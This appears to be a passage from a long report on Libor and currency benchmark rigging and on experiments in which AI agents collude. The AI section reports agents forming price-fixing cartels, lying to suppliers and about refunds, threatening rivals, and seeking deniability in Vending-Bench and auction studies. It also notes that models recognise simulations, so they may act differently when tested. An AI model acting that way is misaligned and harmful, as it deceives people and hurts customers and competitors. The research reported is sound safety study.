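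Some requests were more clearly wrong than others. A trader who asked a colleague to choose the higher of two plausible figures, in a chat that managers could see, may well have thought this was allowed. It is hard to believe the same of a trader who paid a broker to mislead submitters at other banks. Help between banks was often of this second kind, and there it makes sense to speak of a misconduct norm. Within a single bank, some of what spread may have been a bad habit that people thought was part of the job.

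## How were the cases uncovered, and which detection methods worked?

The traders wrote down much of what they did, but years passed before anyone outside their circle read those records with suspicion. Someone first had to suspect that the rates were false. Investigators then had to prove who had arranged what with whom, and the penalties had to deter others from doing the same. A method that worked well for one of these tasks was often little use for the others.

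### How suspicion began

Journalists raised the first public alarm over Libor. In the spring of 2008, the *Wall Street Journal* compared banks' dollar submissions with other signs of their borrowing costs, including the price of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a borrower's default. Banks whose debt costs more to insure should also pay more to borrow, but the submissions barely reflected the differences in insurance costs.

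Youle (2014), in *Essays on Libor Manipulation*, describes a similar comparison between Libor and the rates that dealers bid for dollar deposits held outside the United States. Libor was meant to reflect the asking price for such money, so it should have been higher than the bids. Before August 2007, the banks' submissions were 6 to 12 basis points above the bids. Libor then dropped below the bids, typically by 10 to 40 basis points, and stayed below them until 2011.

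In a crisis, rates that normally move together can diverge for innocent reasons, and the market for credit default swaps had problems too. These comparisons were also too coarse to reveal a figure that was false by one basis point. They suggested that banks were understating dollar rates, but they did not expose the UBS yen trader, who was making requests on most working days in 2008.

The British Bankers' Association threatened to ban any bank that deliberately misquoted its rate. But *LIBOR Games* (Stenfors, 2012) reports that the association's own investigation found no evidence of manipulation. In a June 2008 consultation paper, the association wrongly said that discarding the extreme figures prevented any individual bank from attempting to influence Libor.

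A regulator asked UBS about Libor in June 2009. The *Journal* reported in March 2011 that regulators were investigating several banks. Barclays became the first bank to admit the conduct and settle in June 2012, more than four years after the first article.

The currency cases moved faster. In June 2013 Bloomberg News, citing anonymous dealers, reported that banks were rigging the 4 p.m. fix. The European Commission began investigating that September, according to Collyer Bristow's *Major banks fined over €1bn for FX spot trading cartel* (2019). British and American regulators, who by then had several years' experience of reading traders' chats, imposed their first fines in November 2014.

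Officials could have asked questions earlier, in the spring of 2012, when UBS told a group of senior dealers chaired by the Bank of England that firms were discussing their orders in chat rooms before the fix. The news caused no alarm, perhaps because the FCA does not always consider it improper for banks to match off their orders in advance.

### A test for false submissions

Economists call a search through prices, bids or similar data for patterns that would be very unlikely under normal competition a "screen". Abrantes-Metz and Metz (2012), in *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion*, say a screen can signal possible cheating and help identify who may be responsible. Abrantes-Metz (2014), in *Recent Successes of Screens for Conspiracies and Manipulations*, counts the *Journal*'s comparisons as a screen and notes that the investigations came afterwards.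 She is a consultant who promotes screens, and the order of events doesn't show how much regulators relied on them. But the *Journal*'s articles did prompt UBS to review its own submissions.

Youle and Connan Snider developed a finer test, first published in 2010, that uses the way Libor was trimmed. In the earlier example, sixteen banks would honestly submit 50 to 65 basis points, and the bank at 58 lowers Libor by 0.625 basis points if it submits 50 instead. Submitting 53, the fourth-lowest figure among the other fifteen banks, would have the same effect. Going below 53 would not lower Libor any further and would make the lie easier to notice. A bank that wants a low Libor therefore has a reason to stop at its rivals' fourth-lowest figure, or as near to it as the submitter can guess, while an honest bank has no reason to aim for it.

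Youle took each bank's daily three-month dollar submission and subtracted the fourth-lowest figure among the other fifteen. A result of zero means the bank was exactly at the cut-off. If banks were stopping there on purpose, the results should cluster at zero and thin out just below it.

Honest submissions might bunch in the same way by chance, so he needed a comparison. He fitted a statistical model that predicted each bank's submission from all the banks' recent submissions. In the model, two American banks can move together because their businesses are alike, but no bank has a reason to follow whichever rival is fourth-lowest that day. He repeated the subtraction with the predicted figures and counted how many fell within one basis point below the cut-off.

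| Period | Actual submissions just below the cut-off | Predicted submissions just below it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 to July 2007 | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| August 2007 to August 2008 | 5.5% | 8.3% |
| September 2008 to January 2009 | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| February to September 2009 | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| October 2009 to January 2011 | 10.7% | 10.8% |

Until September 2009, the gap was too large to be due to chance. Many of the submissions that the model placed just below the cut-off were actually at or just above it. After that, the gap disappeared at this band width, though Youle still found one with slightly narrower and wider bands. By then, 62% of submissions were unchanged from the day before, which made the actual and predicted figures hard to tell apart.

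The pattern suggests that banks were trying to profit from their trades, because a bank that only wanted to look healthy would have had no reason to aim for the cut-off. The gap was also widest before the crisis, when banks had less need to hide their borrowing costs.

To measure the test's error rates, Youle ran it on simulated data in which twelve banks sometimes manipulated Libor and four never did. With 500 days of data and strong incentives to cheat, it flagged one manipulating bank 60% of the time and one honest bank 11% of the time. With weak incentives, it flagged them 42% and 23% of the time, so if the other banks behaved like these two, it would flag about five of the twelve manipulating banks and one of the four honest ones.

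The honest bank gets flagged because, on days when its true figure happens to be fourth-lowest, the manipulating banks move their figures next to it. An outsider who sees several figures side by side at the cut-off can't tell which banks moved theirs.

The test also can't show that banks agreed on anything. Bunching at different banks rose and fell together to some extent, but many contracts fall due on the same dates, which gives several banks a reason to cheat at once without any contact. Different banks also pushed in opposite directions at the same time. Youle concluded that the data looked like episodes of uncoordinated manipulation, perhaps with occasional cooperation. The OECD (2013) says a general weakness of screens is that they can't separate explicit from tacit collusion, and Oxera (2018), an economic consultancy, warns that a negative result doesn't prove an industry is free of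 collusion.

It is also hard to know what to look for. Oxera lists stable prices as a sign of collusion, and earlier screens treated stable Libor submissions as suspicious. But the University of Amsterdam's *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017) reports that unusual volatility can be a sign too. In the economists' model, banks sometimes stop cooperating because their positions conflict, and submit more honest figures until they can work together again. If both stability and volatility can be suspicious, an investigator needs a theory of how the particular cartel works to interpret either one.

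*The Lessons from Libor for Detection and Deterrence of Cartel Wrongdoing* also calls for a comparison unaffected by the suspected cheating. Youle didn't have one, because he fitted his model to the same submissions he was testing. His predictions probably reproduced some of the manipulation, which would make the gap look smaller than it was.

### What UBS's own controls missed

UBS caught almost none of the rigging, even though it had information that no outside economist could get, including its traders' positions, their messages and its own borrowing costs.

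After the 2008 articles, UBS's legal and compliance staff checked whether the bank's dollar submissions had followed its trading positions. They gave the calculation to the man who had made those submissions during the four months under review. According to the FSA, he had received and rejected a trader's request in that time but didn't report it. He also compared the submissions with the bank's net position, in which one trader's bet on a higher rate could cancel out another's bet on a lower one. A submission that helped one of them might therefore look unrelated to the bank's interests. The review found nothing suspicious, and UBS did not look at the yen.

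The review led to a new control in August 2008. Managers were to compare submissions each week with the bank's borrowing costs or with the published rate. They had to explain only gaps of more than ten basis points, although the yen trader could make $2 million from a movement of one basis point. The resulting weekly reports were the main tool senior managers had for finding false submissions, and they caught none. Nobody ever prepared a report for the yen. UBS also forgot to send the new procedures to anyone except the people who had drafted them.

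A tighter limit might not have helped much, because all four managers responsible for the new checks already knew about the manipulation.

UBS's internal auditors examined the trading business five times between 2005 and 2010. In the 2009 audit they read the new procedures and some of the weekly reports, but their final report didn't mention how the bank set its Libor figures. The other four audits didn't consider the subject. The bank's monitoring of transactions also missed at least nine wash trades with brokers. Compliance staff didn't notice requests that traders discussed in group emails and open chats.

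In the currency case, UBS did not monitor the chat rooms that its Zurich dealers used. It began to introduce a system for monitoring electronic messages only after October 2013. During the Libor investigation, the bank had looked for other benchmarks with similar problems, but it concentrated on those it submitted figures for. The 4 p.m. currency fix was calculated from trades, so the new controls had little effect on the currency desk.

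### The first bank to confess

Under its leniency rules, the European Commission does not fine the first member to reveal a cartel, and it can reduce the fines of members that cooperate later. Each member therefore has a reason to fear that another will report first.

| Cartel | First to report | Fine avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Yen interest rate derivatives, 2013 decision | UBS | About €2.5 billion |
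| Euro interest rate derivatives, 2013 decision | Barclays | About €690 million |
| Two currency cartels, 2019 decisions | UBS | About €285 million |
| "Sterling Lads" currency chat room, 2021 decision | UBS | About €94 million |

The 2013 figures come from RNZ's *Cartel banks fined 1.7b euros for rigging rates* (2013), and the later ones from Markets Media's *EU fines banks €1bn for FX cartel* and the European Commission (2021). UBS avoided more in fines over the yen cartel than the €1.7 billion the Commission collected over both interest rate cartels. RBS also received full immunity for reporting two cartels in Swiss franc derivatives, according to Constantine Cannon's *European Commission Settles Two Swiss Franc-Related Derivatives Investigations*.

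*Economic Evidence in EU Competition Law* (2016) calls leniency "crucial" to revealing the Libor scandal. That is fair for the cooperation between banks, because a newspaper could compare published figures but couldn't see who had asked for them. But journalists had questioned the figures by 2008. According to Finextra's *Commission levies EUR1.7bn fines on banks for benchmark rigging*, the Commission's euro investigation began with surprise inspections in October 2011. Inquiries elsewhere were already public by then. A bank that confesses once it expects to be caught does more to help prove the case than to start it.

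One bank's confession could also lead others to confess. Because Barclays had immunity in the euro case, Deutsche Bank, RBS and Société Générale could hope only for reduced fines, and all three cooperated to get them. Credit Suisse challenged its fine over "Sterling Lads" in court. The Court of Justice of the European Union announced a ruling that confirmed the bank had taken part but cut its fine from €83.2 million to €28.9 million, because the Commission had miscalculated the sales used to set the fine. Neither side appealed, according to *UBS, EU Commission lay to rest court fight over forex cartel* (Crofts, 2025).

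Leniency may be less good at deterring banks from joining a cartel, because a bank that expects to confess first has less to fear from taking part. UBS was at the centre of the yen scheme but avoided the largest fine of all because it had immunity, which it received again over currencies. But the Commission's immunity did not cover other authorities, and UBS still paid them about $1.5 billion over Libor. Private investors also sued UBS even though it had conditional leniency in the United States, Canada and Switzerland, according to PYMNTS's *UBS has conditional immunity from Competition Bureau for Libor probe*.

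### Informants and recorded messages

People inside UBS first reported its currency dealers in November 2010, two and a half years before the Bloomberg report. More reports followed in December 2011, in February or March 2012, and in October and December 2012. The informants said, among other things, that dealers were passing on clients' confidential information and trading improperly with outsiders. The FCA found that UBS had failed to investigate these reports adequately, although the bank's own reviews in 2011 and 2012 had also found large gaps in its surveillance. The reports gave UBS good reason to be suspicious, and reading the chat rooms would have been an obvious way to check them.

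An informant who goes to a regulator doesn't depend on the employer to follow up. In October 2021 the CFTC awarded nearly $200 million to one whistleblower, its largest award up to then. Press reports linked the payment to Deutsche Bank's Libor case, but the CFTC keeps informants' identities secret and did not name the case. It said the information had contributed significantly to an already open investigation, so the award was for helping to prove a case rather than for revealing one.

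Most of the proof came from messages, because the submissions alone were ambiguous. A figure that looks too low may be an honest mistake, and two figures that move together may be a coincidence. In an exchange that Youle quotes, a Barclays submitter wrote, "I am going 90 although 91 is what I should be posting." That is close to direct evidence that the submitter did not believe the figure, which the UK Supreme Court later said a prosecutor had to prove. A request to a rival bank also shows who took part, when, and which way they wanted the rate to move.

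Investigators could then compare each request with the bank's published submission. The FSA did this for about 100 messages at Barclays and found that the submissions were consistent with the requests about 70% of the time. Some of those matches must have been coincidence, since a trader who asks for a low figure will sometimes get one even if the submitter ignores the request.

Banks had been storing the messages for years while the rigging went on, but the messages became evidence only once someone had a reason to read them.

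### Did the inquiries stop it?

The main evidence on deterrence comes from Gandhi, Golez and colleagues (2018), in *Financial market misconduct and public enforcement*. They examined whether banks that would gain from a higher Libor submitted higher figures, and whether this changed once regulators began to investigate.

Banks don't publish their Libor positions, so the researchers estimated them from share prices. If a bank's shares tend to rise when Libor rises, after allowing for the stock market and the bank's credit risk, the bank probably gains from a higher rate. They measured this link between share price and Libor for 18 listed banks over successive six-month windows. They then tested whether the link predicted each bank's average submission in the following month, after allowing for the bank's size, riskiness and other influences. The data covered twelve combinations of currency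 and borrowing period from 2001 to 2012.

They found that it did, although the effect was small. A typical increase in what a bank stood to gain from a higher Libor went with a submission about 0.07 basis points higher. That is an average over whole months, including many days when nobody was trying to move the rate. The effect was nearly three times as strong for three-month dollar Libor, the rate that the most contracts depended on, as for the other rates.

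Before 2011, the link was strongest at the five listed banks that later received the largest fines. In 2011 and 2012, it vanished at all the banks, fined or not. The official changes to how Libor was run came only in 2013, so they can't explain this. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the threat of fines and lost reputation can stop this kind of misconduct.

Enforcement may not be the only explanation for the decline. UBS had taken its Libor submissions away from traders in September 2009, the month its most active yen trader left, and other banks may have made similar changes. The bunching Youle measured also weakened after that month, so some of the decline may have come before the inquiries intensified. But banks may have reorganised because they feared regulators, in which case enforcement still contributed.

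The later period also covers only two years, compared with nearly ten for the earlier one, so a weak effect would be harder to detect. This is less of a worry because the estimate was close to zero. Share prices are a rough guide to a bank's positions, and may have become less reliable after the crisis. The researchers say their method can't show whether a particular bank was cheating at a particular time, so a regulator couldn't have used it to catch manipulation as it happened.

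They also estimated what the rigging was worth, though the figures are very uncertain. The five banks gained about $4.2 billion in market value from their own attempts and another $11.2 billion or so from other banks' manipulation. The banks paid roughly $7.2 billion in penalties, more than they gained from their own attempts but less than they gained in total.

The currency cases are the strongest reason to doubt that deterrence went very far. Barclays settled over Libor in June 2012 and UBS in December. Dealers at both banks belonged to the "Essex Express" currency cartel, which lasted until 31 July 2012. Another currency cartel, which UBS reported, continued until 31 January 2013. Enforcement may well have ended the rigging of Libor, but currency dealers at the same banks kept cooperating with their rivals while that enforcement was under way.

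### Removing the opportunity

New Libor rules that took effect in 2013 required each bank to name a person responsible for its submissions and keep records for auditors. Each bank's figure also stayed secret for three months instead of appearing the same day. In February 2014, ICE Benchmark Administration took over running Libor from the British Bankers' Association.

The delay made it harder for a trader to check whether a rival had kept a promise, and it gave banks less reason to understate their costs to impress investors. But it kept outsiders from spotting a suspicious figure the same day. Youle thought a delay was a sensible compromise, because permanent secrecy would have made cheating safer and immediate publication made tacit collusion easier.

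He also proposed using the median submission instead of the average of the middle half. A bank would then have to guess where the median would fall, and could shift its own figure only a little before another bank's became the median. In his simulations for the third quarter of 2009, this removed nearly all of the downward bias from trading positions. But it could make the bias worse if one bank could be fairly sure of submitting the median.

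Regulators eventually replaced Libor with rates based on actual trades. The main dollar replacement is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from overnight loans backed by US government bonds. These loans total more than $1 trillion a day, so a bank would have to trade very large sums to move the rate.

However, basing a benchmark on actual trades is not enough by itself to prevent collusion. The currency fix had always been based on trades, and dealers tried to rig it anyway. The Amsterdam economists warned that the versions of Libor and Euribor planned for 2017 would remain open to collusion, because banks could manipulate the transactions used to calculate the rates.

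WM/Reuters lengthened the window for the fix from one minute to five in February 2015. If a dealer had to sell £200 million to account for a fifth of all the selling in one minute, the same share of a five-minute window would take £1 billion, assuming steady trading. Other traders also have more time to step in when the price looks too low. Dealers could still pool their orders, but they would need far more of them.

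Closer supervision can also lead people to disguise what they say. After UBS took submissions away from its traders, some of them presented their requests as "market colour", general news about the market that submitters were allowed to consider. The FSA found at least 15 improper messages from this period. In June 2010 a former submitter told a manager that he was going to set the six-month figure one basis point higher. When the manager said he didn't think the former submitter still set it, the former submitter replied that he gave his "opinion" to the desk that did.

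There is less direct evidence that surveillance drove collusion onto private phones. In September 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the CFTC fined a group of financial firms, including Barclays, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank and UBS, more than $1.8 billion in total because staff had discussed business on personal phones and the firms had not kept the messages. Some employees may have wanted to avoid monitoring, but messaging apps were also convenient, especially during the pandemic. The regulators did not accuse the firms of collusion in these cases, and nobody could check for it where the messages were gone.

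## Do AI agents collude when they can talk to one another?

Investigators in the bank cases had to find the traders' messages years later, but researchers who experiment with AI agents can save every message and decide whether the agents may send any.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, apparently all running on Anthropic's Claude models. Every agent paid the same wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. Customers in this kind of game buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down almost to 10.

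When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one of them wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would cover which niche. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic reports no difference between cartels of three and eight in how hard they were to hold together, although in theory the larger one should be harder.

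When Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, they still colluded, using a public price board to match one another's prices to the penny. The board served the same purpose as the daily publication of each bank's Libor submission, because any seller could see at once whether another had undercut it.

But identical prices don't prove collusion, because sellers with the same costs who compete hard also end up charging the same price, though a much lower one. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far above 10 the agents' prices settled, and Anthropic gives no prices for either version of the game. It also doesn't say how many games it ran. These omissions are less of a problem for the first version, where the agents put their agreement in writing.

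Anthropic's explanation is that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so if one is inclined to keep its price up, the others probably are too. But this similarity can also undermine cooperation. In another Anthropic experiment, agents that could talk to one another played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone does it. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

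### Auctions with a chat channel

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, simulated markets in which both buyers and sellers name prices. They defined collusion as secretive cooperation that harms another party. Sellers that could message each other directly were more inclined to collude, and some models were more inclined than others. The agents' behaviour also depended on whether they were overseen and whether an authority figure was pressing them to act urgently. A model's tendency to collude therefore varies with its circumstances, as UBS's varied across its trading desks.

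*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* reports collusion rates for thirteen models in a similar auction. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds without seeing one another's current offers. The price of each trade was halfway between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. If a buyer bids 93, a seller who asks 50 gets 71.50, and a seller who asks 70 gets 81.50. But a seller who asks for more may lose the buyer to a rival who asks for less. If all three sellers agree to ask at least 70 and keep to the agreement, a seller can ask 70 without being undercut.

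The prompt instructed each agent to maximise its total profit. It described the agent as acting "solely as an execution algorithm", with a separate system handling risk checks. It also described an optional messaging tool similar to WhatsApp. It neither suggested nor forbade coordinating with anyone.

With every model, sellers proposed minimum prices to their rivals in at least some games, and some arranged to take turns winning trades. One GPT-4o seller suggested that it ask 70 and its rival 71, so that it would win the trade, and that they swap prices in the next round. The Libor traders exchanged favours in much the same way, though they often waited longer for a favour to be returned.

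Another model, OpenAI's o3, read the records of the games and rated how illegal each agent's conduct was on a scale from 0 to 10. The table gives the share of games in which an agent scored 7 or more.

| Developer | Share of games scored 7 or more |
|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4: 75%; Grok 3 Mini: 30%; Grok 3 Beta: 19% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 71%; V3: 26% |
| OpenAI | o4-mini: 62%; o3: 51%; GPT-4o: 23% |
| Alibaba | Qwen-3 235B: 57% |
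| Mistral | Medium 3: 47% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 39% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 36%; Claude Sonnet 4: 32% |

Models that reason at length before answering mostly scored higher than models from the same developer that don't, and the difference was clearest between R1 and V3. But Anthropic's two models ran without their reasoning mode, so the table can't show whether Claude was really less inclined to collude than the others.

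The scores are not very reliable. No lawyer or economist checked a sample of them, and o3 graded every model's games, including its own. It gave 9 out of 10 to a seller that had repeatedly agreed on a price with one buyer. In most markets that is an ordinary sale, although in a sealed auction it may unfairly shut out other sellers. Some games also mixed different models, so a model's rate depends partly on which others it played with. In one of these games, o3 gave the maximum score both to Grok 4, for proposing a minimum price, and to Gemini 2.5 Pro, for setting up a rota.

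The agents' messages are better evidence of collusion than the illegality scores. One Gemini seller wrote to the others, "We must stay firm and not undercut," which is clearly a proposal not to compete on price. Even when sellers couldn't message each other, some agents coordinated by arranging bids and asking prices with a buyer.

### Talking without higher prices

An agreement to raise prices doesn't always raise them. Neves and Bussmann, in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, a 2026 study from Brazil's competition authority that a Stanford journal published, simulated two firms selling similar products. Each unit cost $2 to make. A firm's sales in each round were

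1,400 − 200 × (its own price) + 100 × (its rival's price).

If each firm chooses its best price given the other's, both charge $6 and earn $3,200 a round. If they act as one company, both charge $8 and earn $3,600. A firm that cheats by charging $6.50 earns $4,050 until the other reacts. It gains $450 once, then loses $400 in every later round because both are back to charging $6. Cheating therefore pays only if the firm values a dollar earned next round at less than about 53 cents today.

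Both firms ran on the same model, either Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash or Sabiá-3, which a Brazilian company trained to work in Portuguese. The prompt told them to maximise profit and, in the runs below, also encouraged them to experiment with their prices. They could see the prices and profits from the last 20 rounds. In some runs they could also talk before setting prices, about anything that might help them earn more.

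| Model and language | Median prices, no talking | Median prices, talking | Average profit per firm, no talking | Average profit per firm, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | $7.30 and $7.30 | $6.79 and $6.82 | $3,371 | $3,085 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | $8.30 and $8.30 | $4.95 and $5.44 | $3,557 | $2,729 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | $7.01 and $8.90 | $7.02 and $7.21 | $3,311 | $3,099 |

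The firms that talked earned less than those that didn't, and less than the $3,200 they would have made by competing normally. The Portuguese-speaking Gemini firms usually charged less than the competitive price. Neves and Bussmann see the conversations as strong evidence of coordination, but on these figures the coordination failed to raise profits.

The researchers picked the runs behind each row as representative, so the differences between languages, and even the effect of talking, could be partly chance. Their own explanation is that the talking agents were cautious, often wrote about avoiding price wars and collusion, and took about 150 rounds to settle on a pattern.

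The firms talked about being cautious but mostly did not act on it. In round 17, one of the English-speaking firms asked whether the other had considered price collusion. The two agreed that a "more subtle approach" was better, then settled on increases of 5 to 10 cents. A firm could go up to 15 cents if it explained itself afterwards. Much later, one of them pointed out that sharing price information could look like collusion and asked for ideas that would work "without raising any red flags". The British traders of government bonds broke competition law by sharing less information than this, and the Competition and Markets Authority did not have to show that their prices had changed.

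### An offer of an unfair advantage

In these experiments the researchers decided whether the agents had a private channel, but in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) let the agents choose. They placed twelve models in two four-player games, one based on bluffing and the other on sharing a resource. An agent could accept or refuse either a hidden channel or secret strategic advice, which it would share with a partner of its choice. Agents given the standard offer were told outright that the aid was secret and unfair to the other players. There was no penalty for refusing.

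Ten of the twelve models accepted both aids at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, always refused. The researchers then changed the wording of the offer. The table shows how often five of the models accepted the hidden channel.

| Model | Offer calls it secret and unfair | Neutral wording | Offer raises ethical concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
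| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The neutral wording still made clear that the channel was private and that the other players would not have it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused the openly unfair offer and always accepted the neutral one. It still refused every time when the researchers removed only the statement that the advantage was unfair, and accepted only when they also removed the adversarial language. Zeng and Rudzicz found that newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the openly unfair offer and accepted the neutral one. They point out that someone who wanted agents to collude would have no reason to use the wording that makes them refuse.

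The 100% figures for the other ten models don't show a particular preference for collusion, because those models also accepted 95% to 100% of the time when the researchers offered a fair aid that every player could have. The two models that refused the unfair offer are more informative. Under neutral wording, they accepted harmless aids no more than 37% of the time but accepted secret ones 49% to 100% of the time.

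The instruction to win explains some of the acceptances. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed it, the rate at which GPT-4.1 accepted the secret advice fell from 100% to 14%. But GPT-4.1 still always accepted the hidden channel, and the eight open-weight models accepted as often as before.

Some agents may also have treated the offer as part of the rules, since it appeared to come from the game's designer. Without any mention of the designer, GPT-4.1 accepted the channel 52% of the time and the smallest Qwen model never did. Acceptance rates for most of the other models hardly changed.

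### The vending machine cartels

The longest-running case comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses. In its Vending-Bench simulation, an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, and set prices. In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with, and pay one another.

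The simulation's instructions tell the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance at the end of the year. According to *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's safety reports, the instructions in the Arena also threaten to shut down agents that underperform.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, organised a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, it recruited all three of its competitors, including Gemini 3 Pro and an older Claude model. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought only from them, and got a 40% discount. Its successor, Opus 4.7, and a more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, later formed cartels too, lied about paying refunds, and used their position as a competitor's supplier to dictate that competitor's prices.

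Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, reports that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting agents that tried to exploit it had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, which no longer showed the dishonesty but fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

Andon Labs, which made the test, reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that the lying and the attempts to control rivals had gone, but that the price-fixing had only become less frequent. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists cartels among the behaviours that "disappeared" when Anthropic removed the training. But Anthropic's explanation refers to dishonesty and does not mention cartels.

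In one run, Opus 4.8 considered in its private reasoning whether another agent might report it for collusion, since the simulation included a tool for reporting unfair behaviour. It concluded that "price coordination via messaging is allowed in this sim", accepted the deal, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened competitors that broke their agreements, warning that one of them "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom".

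Even the link between the training and the dishonesty is uncertain from the outside, because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 may differ in many other ways and Anthropic has published no comparison of otherwise identical models with and without the training. It is also unclear how much removing the training hurts performance. With reasoning set to the maximum, Opus 4.8 finished the solo simulation with $2,992, against $10,937 for Opus 4.7. At the "High" setting, the gap was much smaller, at $5,787 against $7,971. Andon Labs suspects that at the maximum setting Opus 4.8 reasoned so much that it kept running out of room to remember things.

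Collusion reappeared in a later model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

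Fable 5 started cartels but still finished behind both of its rivals. A seller outside a cartel can do well by undercutting it, and Andon Labs notes that customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. GPT-5.5 may have benefited from this, though Fable 5 also did worse than Opus 4.7 when it had no competitors.

In the next reported round, in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The Japanese site TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, just ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke truces as well.

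### Did the agents think it was only a game?

Opus 4.8 often wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. If no real customer pays the higher price, fixing prices may be no worse than bluffing at poker, and a well-behaved model could fix prices in a test but refuse to for a real shop. The instruction to do whatever it takes makes this explanation more plausible, since a model could take it as permission to fix prices.

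The idea that the agents saw the simulation as a harmless game doesn't fit some of what they wrote. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". An agent that thought it was playing a harmless game would have little reason to want deniability. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to collude in the same simulation and gave ethical reasons. When Opus 4.8 refused, its reasons were mostly about being caught, and it described one scheme as "risky and probably against the rules".

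These private notes don't reliably show why a model acted as it did. But agents with such notes might behave differently if they believed that nobody would punish them, or that real people would get hurt. A simulation can't easily show which belief would change their behaviour, because the newest models are good at recognising simulations. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Opus 4.8 to tell real work from synthetic copies of the same tasks, it was right 79% of the time.

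### Recruitment, favours and secrecy

The agents used many of the traders' methods. They approached competitors privately, took turns winning, and held one another to their promises. Fable 5's "market stabilization" resembles the "market colour" that UBS traders used to disguise their requests after the bank took Libor submissions away from them. NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 refused one cartel invitation in writing while privately planning to match its competitors' prices, which would leave behind an innocent-looking message.

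The AI agents, however, recruited partners much faster and more crudely than the traders did. The yen trader began with people he already knew and spent years building his network. Currency dealers questioned a newcomer's sponsor before admitting the newcomer, because a bad choice could expose them all. Claude agents in Anthropic's game proposed coordinating in the first round. In the bluffing game, GPT-4.1 nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for the secret advice, but Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. The models chose without knowing how a partner had behaved before, and they faced no penalty for being turned down.

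The agents also had no bonus to earn, no job to lose and no friends at the rival firm. The yen trader got help largely through pay and friendship, yet the agents colluded without either. This may be partly because the experiments made collusion easy. The agents had a goal that higher prices would serve, a few competitors, a way to reach them and, in most cases, no rule against colluding. A trader at a bank had to weigh the same kind of gain against the risk of dismissal or prison. The nearest equivalent for an agent was the tool for reporting unfair behaviour, which occasionally seemed to deter Opus 4.8.

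Training may partly take the place of pay as an incentive to collude. If developers reward a model for making money in simulated businesses, it may learn that colluding is a good way to do so, even though it gains nothing from the sales itself. This would fit what Anthropic found about Opus 4.7, but the company has not described the model's training in enough detail to tell whether this happened.

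The currency dealers asked one another to protect the group even against other offices of their own banks. None of the experiments tested that kind of loyalty. Every agent in the pricing games and the Arena had only its own profit to look after. Opus 4.8 wrote in one run that "the collusion held perfectly", but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had suggested. The two bond traders' "brick wall" lasted no more than two hours, but they went on exchanging prices for another three years.

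## Do AI agents collude without talking, and does a mix of models prevent it?

Investigators proved most of the bank cases from messages, but sellers that keep prices high just by watching one another leave no such record. They may not be breaking competition law either, since illegal collusion generally requires an agreement. Anthropic's agents matched one another's prices even without a private channel, but Anthropic didn't publish those prices. Other researchers have measured how high prices go in such markets.

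### From simple algorithms to language models

Most of these experiments use a market that the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues set up in 2020. Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make. The more one seller raises its price, the more of its customers switch to the other seller or stop buying. If each seller charges the most profitable price given the other's, both charge $1.47. A single owner of both firms would charge $1.92 for each product.

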